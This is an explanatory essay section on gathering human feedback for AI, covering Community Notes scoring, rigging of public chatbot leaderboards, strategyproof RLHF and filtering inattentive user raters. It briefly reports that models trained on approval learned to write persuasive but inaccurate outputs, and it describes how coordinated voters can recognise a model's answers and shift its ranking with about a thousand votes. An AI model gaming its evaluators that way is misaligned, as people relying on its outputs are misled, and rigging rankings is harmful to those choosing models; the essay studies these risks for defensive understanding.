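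Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and the baseline and generosity add up to 0.3 for everyone. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. Note A pleases 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one. Its helpfulness h and slant s must then satisfy 0.3 + h + s = 0.9 and 0.3 + h − s = 0.1, so h = 0.2 and s = 0.4. Note B pleases both camps:

| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | Share of all votes | Helpfulness |
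|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.20 |
| Note B | 80% | 76% | 79.6% | 0.48 |

A simple vote would put note A first, but only note B appears. Recruiting more supporters from the larger camp wouldn't help note A. The real algorithm also pulls its estimates toward zero, most strongly for helpfulness, which makes it even harder for one-sided support to get a note published.

A developer could score AI responses in the same way to find answers that people with different politics accept. But agreement across camps doesn't make a note true. If both camps trust a confident tone or a long list of links, the formula will rate notes with those features as helpful. It also doesn't help with questions on which the camps honestly disagree, and it leaves most notes unseen. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes in X's public data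 had never been shown.

That may discourage people who volunteer for influence. NBC News reported in June 2025 that the number of notes submitted each month had roughly halved since January. Interest could also have fallen because the US election was over, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI programs write notes, while people still do the rating. Researchers, some of them from X, have proposed training note-writing models on those ratings, which would make the volunteers feedback raters for AI training. The researchers acknowledge that models might learn to write persuasive notes that aren't accurate, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained small models to win evaluators' approval. AI writers could also produce more notes than volunteers have time to check, and people may be less willing to rate a machine's notes than to write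 their own.

### Votes on public chatbot rankings

Public ranking sites such as Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, get comparisons from visitors who want to try several chatbots for free. A visitor asks a question, sees two answers without the models' names, and votes for one. The site combines the votes into a ranking with a method like Bradley-Terry. Visitors ask questions they care about, but the site's operators know little about who they are or whether they read both answers.

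In 2024 Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal estimated that if 10% of votes were careless or hostile, a model could move by up to five places in the ranking. The top models are often close together, so a small bias can change their order. Suppose model A wins 52% of honest votes against model B. Random votes would shrink A's lead but wouldn't favor B. If 4% of all votes went to B regardless of the answers, A's share would fall to 0.96 × 52% = 49.9%, and B would rank higher.

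Coordinated voters first have to recognize their favorite model's answers. In a 2025 simulation, Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that they could, and that about a thousand votes could change the ranking. Sites can make such campaigns harder by limiting how often people vote and checking for unusual voting patterns. A company whose income depends on its rank has a much stronger motive than a bored visitor, so a site should worry more about a small organized group than about many careless individuals.

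### When exaggerating a preference pays

A rater who wants to influence an AI model may gain by misreporting her preferences even when nobody pays or scores her. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze raters who care only about how the trained model behaves. They call a training method strategyproof if honesty is always at least as good for a rater as pretending to have other preferences, whatever the other raters do. If D is the data she would give honestly, D′ is the data she would give while pretending, and R is everyone else's data, this means that

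expected value to her of the model trained on D and R ≥ expected value to her of the model trained on D′ and R

The paper shows with a two-person example that existing methods fail this test. Suppose a model can write condolence letters in one of two styles. The first rater cares only about how concise a letter is, the second cares only about warmth, and the developer picks the style with the higher total value:

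| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first rater (concise) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value to the second rater (warm) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first claims to dislike warmth | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer picks style A. The first rater can get the developer to pick style B instead by consistently voting against warm letters, as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes concision. She gains 0.25 and the second rater loses 0.50.

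In a second example, one rater among many ruins the result for everyone else by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. This is a worst case, in which the other raters' preferences are so weak that one strong claim outweighs them all.

This kind of exaggeration is hard to catch because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a strong preference shows up as consistency. A rater who slightly prefers short answers might honestly choose them 60% of the time. If she chooses them 99% of the time instead, the fitted reward gap becomes about eleven times as large. On repeated pairs, her two answers would match 98% of the time instead of 52%, so exaggerating would make her look more careful on a self-consistency check.

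### What it costs to make honesty safe

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method gives k raters only 1/k of the total value they could have had. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting under which the only strategyproof rule for three or more possible outcomes is to follow one fixed voter. Strategyproof rules that use chance can also pick a voter at random or choose between two fixed options.

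Suppose ten raters each have a different favorite style, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten find an eleventh style almost as good as their favorite. Choosing the eleventh style gives them a total of nearly 10, while following any one rater gives them 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) nevertheless uses following a randomly chosen rater as its main example of a strategyproof rule. The loss from following one rater is much smaller when tastes are similar, and it disappears if all ten want the same thing.

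To avoid such losses, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a method that is only nearly strategyproof. The developer fits a separate reward model to each rater's comparisons, which gives each feature a weight with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters, instead of the average. Finally, it trains the AI model to do as well as possible under the least favorable medians that the margins of error allow.

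Using the median limits how far a rater can shift the result by exaggerating. Suppose five raters' weights for warmth are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.5. The average is 0.1 and the median is 0.2, so either rule produces warmer letters. If the last rater falsely reports a weight of −3, the average falls to −0.4 and the letters turn cold, but the median is still 0.2.

With d features and n comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. It also depends on how varied her comparisons are. The training signal loses some accuracy in return. Leaving out some smaller factors, the gap between the result and the best possible model is at most proportional to

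√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median and shrinks as the pool of raters grows. The second comes from errors in estimating each rater's weights and grows with the pool. Doubling the number of raters doubles the second term unless each rater also makes four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many across the pool. This is an upper limit, so the actual effect may be smaller, but it is discouraging for a project with thousands of raters who each do a little work.

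The guarantees also make the strong assumption that training can change each feature without affecting the others. The two letter styles violate it because the more concise style is also colder. The first term shrinks only if the median and average opinions are about the same in a large pool. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike warmth (−0.1) and 40% care about it a great deal (+1). The median is −0.1 and the average is 0.34, however many raters join. A median limits the effect of exaggeration because it ignores how strongly raters feel, but this means it also ignores strong preferences that are honest.

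The paper contains no experiments, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. A single paid rater in a pool of thousands has too little influence for lying to be worth the trouble. The theory matters more for small groups of specialists and for volunteers who can organize.

### Ordinary users as raters

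Chatbot companies can also get comparisons from their own customers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her question and asks which she prefers. She knows what she wanted to find out, while a hired rater can only guess, but she has no reason to read both answers carefully. The company also can't plant hidden test questions or repeat items, because users choose what to ask.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose using a stronger model for one of the answers and a weaker model for the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer in a share μ of cases, a user with attentiveness η, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention, will choose it with probability

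½ + η × (μ − ½)

If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, one who clicks at random on half the items picks it 62% of the time, and one who always clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, then uses each user's choices to estimate how attentive that user is. The company keeps the data from users who score well and discards the rest.

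Fifty comparisons give only a rough estimate. On average, the fully attentive user would choose the stronger model 37 times and the half-attentive one 31 times. If the company kept only users who chose it at least 34 times, it would wrongly reject about 13% of fully attentive users and keep about 23% of half-attentive ones. The company also has to know μ, which Cai and Li suggest estimating from a few dozen comparisons by experts. With 30 comparisons, that estimate would typically be off by about eight percentage points.

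Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. They trained a model on all the data, on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and on users selected by their true attentiveness, which a real company wouldn't know. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model:

| How often the stronger model's answer is better | All users | Selected by estimate | Selected by true attentiveness |
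|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the two models differed in quality, but not when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users could not then be told apart.

The simulation is an easy test because its careless users clicked at random. Suppose instead that a careless user always picks the longer answer, and that the stronger model writes it 80% of the time. That user will choose the stronger model 80% of the time and seem more attentive than someone who reads everything. A careful reader who prefers the weaker model's plainer style will look careless, and the company will discard her opinion.

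Filtering out raters can change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing AI feedback data. The majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't show whether the new verdicts were better. A company could give doubtful users less weight instead of excluding them, but it should still check whose opinions lose influence.

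Cai and Li also suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. Their estimate of attentiveness would then become a rater score, and users who wanted the badge would do best to pick the answer they guessed came from the stronger model, even if they found the other more useful.
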